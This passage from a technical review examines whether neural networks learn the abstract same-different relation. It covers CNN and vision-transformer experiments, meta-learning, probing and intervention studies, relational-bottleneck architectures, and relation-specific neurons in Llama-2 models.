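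Training on nine of the ten kinds improved results on the tenth, but every network still did poorly on the lines. After training on all ten, the networks did poorly on three of four new kinds, although they could judge almost perfectly, on the same pictures, whether the lower object was to the right of the upper one. Most of their mistakes were calling different objects the same. Puebla and Bowers conclude that the networks had not learned the abstract relation.

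Some of these mistakes may come from a poor representation of the objects rather than from the comparison between them. In several of the hardest sets, the two different objects have the same pieces in a different arrangement. The joined squares are mirror images, the arrowheads point the other way, or one shape is a scrambled copy of the other. A network that compared the right objects but represented only which pieces they contain would classify them as the same. The ResNets also average each channel over all positions before the final layers, which discards some of the arrangement. This would not explain the failure on straight lines of different lengths.

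The same explanation could apply to a Siamese version, which received the two objects separately and averaged in the same way. This version still did poorly on the scrambled shapes and the lines, so isolating the objects is not enough.

Training also matters. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small designs of the 2018 study and trained them on ten kinds of picture at once. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed near 50% for most kinds. They then used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights *θ* that work well after a short practice step on one kind of picture:

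*θ*′ = *θ* − α∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *L* is the error on the practice pictures and α is the size of the step. Ordinary training reduces the error at *θ*, while meta-learning reduces it at *θ*′. On the same data, the six-layer network became almost perfect on the kinds it had trained on. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for every kind except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes.

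This is good evidence that the design of these networks wasn't the obstacle. It doesn't fully answer Puebla and Bowers, because their networks had no labelled examples of the new kind of picture, while a meta-learning network adjusts to between four and ten of them before it is tested.

### Pretrained networks that generalise

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found networks that needed no such practice. They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, starting from random weights, from training on ImageNet, or from CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with their captions. They trained each further on 6,400 pictures of pairs and tested it on objects it had not seen. Starting from random weights, neither design did better than guessing on squiggles, which are closed outlines without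 colour or texture. The CLIP transformer did much better:

| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

These values are medians of five runs, one of which generalised much less well on squiggles. The top row shows about the closest that any of these experiments comes to a general concept of sameness.

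The lower rows show how a network can learn a general comparison but apply it to the wrong property. When two coloured shapes differ, they differ in colour and texture as well as outline, so a network can succeed by comparing colours alone. It then can't tell two different black squiggles apart. Tartaglini and colleagues found that transformers tend to compare colour or texture unless the training pictures lack both.

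They also tested a linear probe on the CLIP transformer's final output before the transformer had any training on pairs. The probe distinguished same from different with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the kind of picture. So sameness can become linearly separable by the end of a network even if the network wasn't trained to judge it.

### Objects first, then the comparison

A vision transformer can compare distant parts of an image from its first layer, because it isn't limited to small windows. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for where in the network this comparison happens. They trained a CLIP transformer to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both properties matched. A harder task used two pairs of objects, and the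 right answer was "same" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. The model reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

They then measured where each attention mechanism gathers information for an object's patches. Attention within the object peaks at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaks at layer 6 in the two-object task and at layer 5 in the two-pair task, where attention between the pairs peaks later. After layer 6, nearly all attention from the object's patches goes to background patches, which the model may use as storage.

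Attention only shows where information can flow, so Lepori and colleagues also changed the model's internal numbers and watched its answers:

- **Swapping a property.** They searched for the directions that encode an object's colour and replaced their values with those from another picture. A red square and a blue square normally give "different". If the swap gives the blue square the code for red, the answer should change to "same". This worked in the first few layers, for colour and shape separately, but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards.
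- **Inventing a property.** They gave both objects the same new code for colour or shape, or two different new codes. The model judged these correctly when the codes were sums of existing ones, less reliably when they were blends, and not at all when they were random numbers. The changes worked best in layers 2 and 3.
- **Changing the judgement.** In the task with two pairs, a linear probe for whether a pair matches became highly accurate at about layer 5. Adding the direction for "different" to a matching pair at that layer made the model treat it as a pair that doesn't match. Adding "same" to a pair that already matched had no such effect.

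The model therefore compares codes for colour and shape rather than looking up memorised pairs, although it can't compare arbitrary codes. By layer 5 it has a direction that represents "same", whichever objects match. In deeper layers the probe remains accurate, but adding the direction no longer has the intended effect, so the model still holds the information there but no longer uses it.

The experiment by Lepori and colleagues is the clearest evidence on what early layers contribute. Early layers supply the things that later layers compare, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they represent the relation between separate objects. Lepori and colleagues studied directions and whole layers, so their results don't show whether any single unit in layer 5 responds to "same".

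How the early layers represent the objects strongly affects accuracy. A transformer trained from random weights on a limited set of shape and colour combinations got only 76.5% of new two-object pictures right. Adding a penalty that pushed layer 3 to keep shape and colour in separate halves of its numbers raised this to 94.6%. In the task with two pairs, good representations of the objects were not enough, because the model also had to compare them later. Accuracy there rose from 50.1% to 94.1% only with a further penalty that encouraged the right order of attention.

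Lepori and colleagues also found this order in DINOv2 and in a network pretrained on ImageNet, but not in an older version of DINO on the harder task or in the network trained from random weights without penalties.

### The relational bottleneck

Some researchers instead build the comparison into the design. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, use this name for any mechanism that passes on relations between things and withholds the things themselves. The usual relation is an inner product, in which one multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. If dog is (1, 0) and cat is (0, 1), dog with dog gives 1 and dog with cat gives 0. The sequence dog, cat, dog then becomes this table:

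| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence plane, car, plane gives the same table if the codes for plane and car also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Later layers receive only the table, so whatever they learn from dogs and cats applies immediately to planes and cars.

An inner product gives the same result in either order, so it suits the relation "same" but not "larger". Giving each thing two codes, one for each side of the comparison, solves this. For example, a thing of size *s* could have the codes (*s*, 1) and (1, −*s*). Comparing a thing of size 5 with one of size 3 then gives (5, 1) · (1, −3) = 5 − 3 = 2, and reversing the order gives −2.

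Webb and colleagues describe a network of this type that learned rules such as "the first and third are the same" when trained on only 5 of 100 objects. Ordinary designs, including a transformer, did well when training included all the objects but generalised poorly when training left out most of them. Puebla and Bowers note as a limitation that this network receives each object as a separate image. It therefore starts with the objects already isolated, as the Siamese networks do.

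Ordinary networks pass on the features of objects along with any comparison, so later layers can rely on those features. Kim and colleagues had observed this in a "relation network", which uses ordinary layers to compare every pair of positions. They trained it on 11 of the 12 combinations of six colours and two shapes. It was about 90% accurate on those but no better than chance on the twelfth, although the training data included that colour and that shape in other combinations.

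Ordinary networks can still learn relations, as the CLIP transformer did. Webb and colleagues accept that large language models solve analogies about as well as college students, and argue only that these models need far more data than people do. A transformer computes inner products between positions as part of attention, but it builds the output it passes on from the contents of those positions. This complicates the search for a "same" unit, because a transformer can represent a relation in an attention score, which belongs to a pair of positions and is not the output of any unit.

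### Relations in language models

Language models also have to handle relations that the text names, such as being the chief executive of a company. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for neurons that respond to such a relation whichever company or person is involved. They used 12 relations and two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. For each relation, the search went as follows:

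1. Write prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?" and keep those that the model answers correctly.
2. Add four times as many prompts about other relations.
3. Average each neuron's output over the tokens of each prompt, and rank the prompts by this average.
4. Score the neuron by how consistently prompts about the relation come first. A perfect neuron scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.2, because a fifth of the prompts are about the relation.
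5. Keep the 3,000 neurons with the highest scores.

The smaller model has about 836,000 candidates, including the outputs of the feed-forward block's last set of weights. Some of the 3,000 are therefore not neurons in the sense this report uses for other language models.

Most of the selected neurons are in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which neurons specific to a language, such as French or German, were mostly in the first and last few layers. They suggest that the model has to process the words before it can represent a relation, and point to other studies that extracted vectors for particular functions from middle layers.

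For most relations, setting the 3,000 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on facts about companies, people and places that had not been used to select the neurons. Setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. Accuracy was rarely lost entirely, and the number of neurons that mattered varied widely between relations. Setting just 50 to zero reduced accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, while the model still got about 20% of people's occupations right with 50,000 set to zero.

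The neurons also work together. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model answered 103 prompts correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but wrongly with 3,000 off. With only the additional 2,000 off, it got just 25 of those prompts wrong.

Some neurons belong to more than one relation. The lists for "occupation" and "position in a sport" share 297 neurons, whereas two random lists of 3,000 would share about 11. The lists for "mother" and "father" share 2,053, partly because the prompts are about many of the same people. Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers about another.

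Liu and colleagues used the same method to find neurons for concepts such as "company" and "landmark", with prompts that didn't involve the original relations. In the larger model, the neurons for a company's chief executive overlapped noticeably with those for "company", and the neurons for a landmark's continent with those for "landmark". But most neurons were on only a relation list or only a concept list.

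This is fairly good evidence that the models represent the relation in a question separately from the question's subject. It is weaker evidence about comparison, because a prompt about a chief executive names the relation and only one of the two things, and the model has to supply the other. A neuron could score highly by detecting the word "CEO", without relating the two things. The neurons selected with English prompts also affected answers in nearly all of the five other languages tested, so they probably don't just detect English words, but they could still be detecting the topic. Giving the model both a company and a person, and asking whether the person runs the company, would be closer to the test with the socks.
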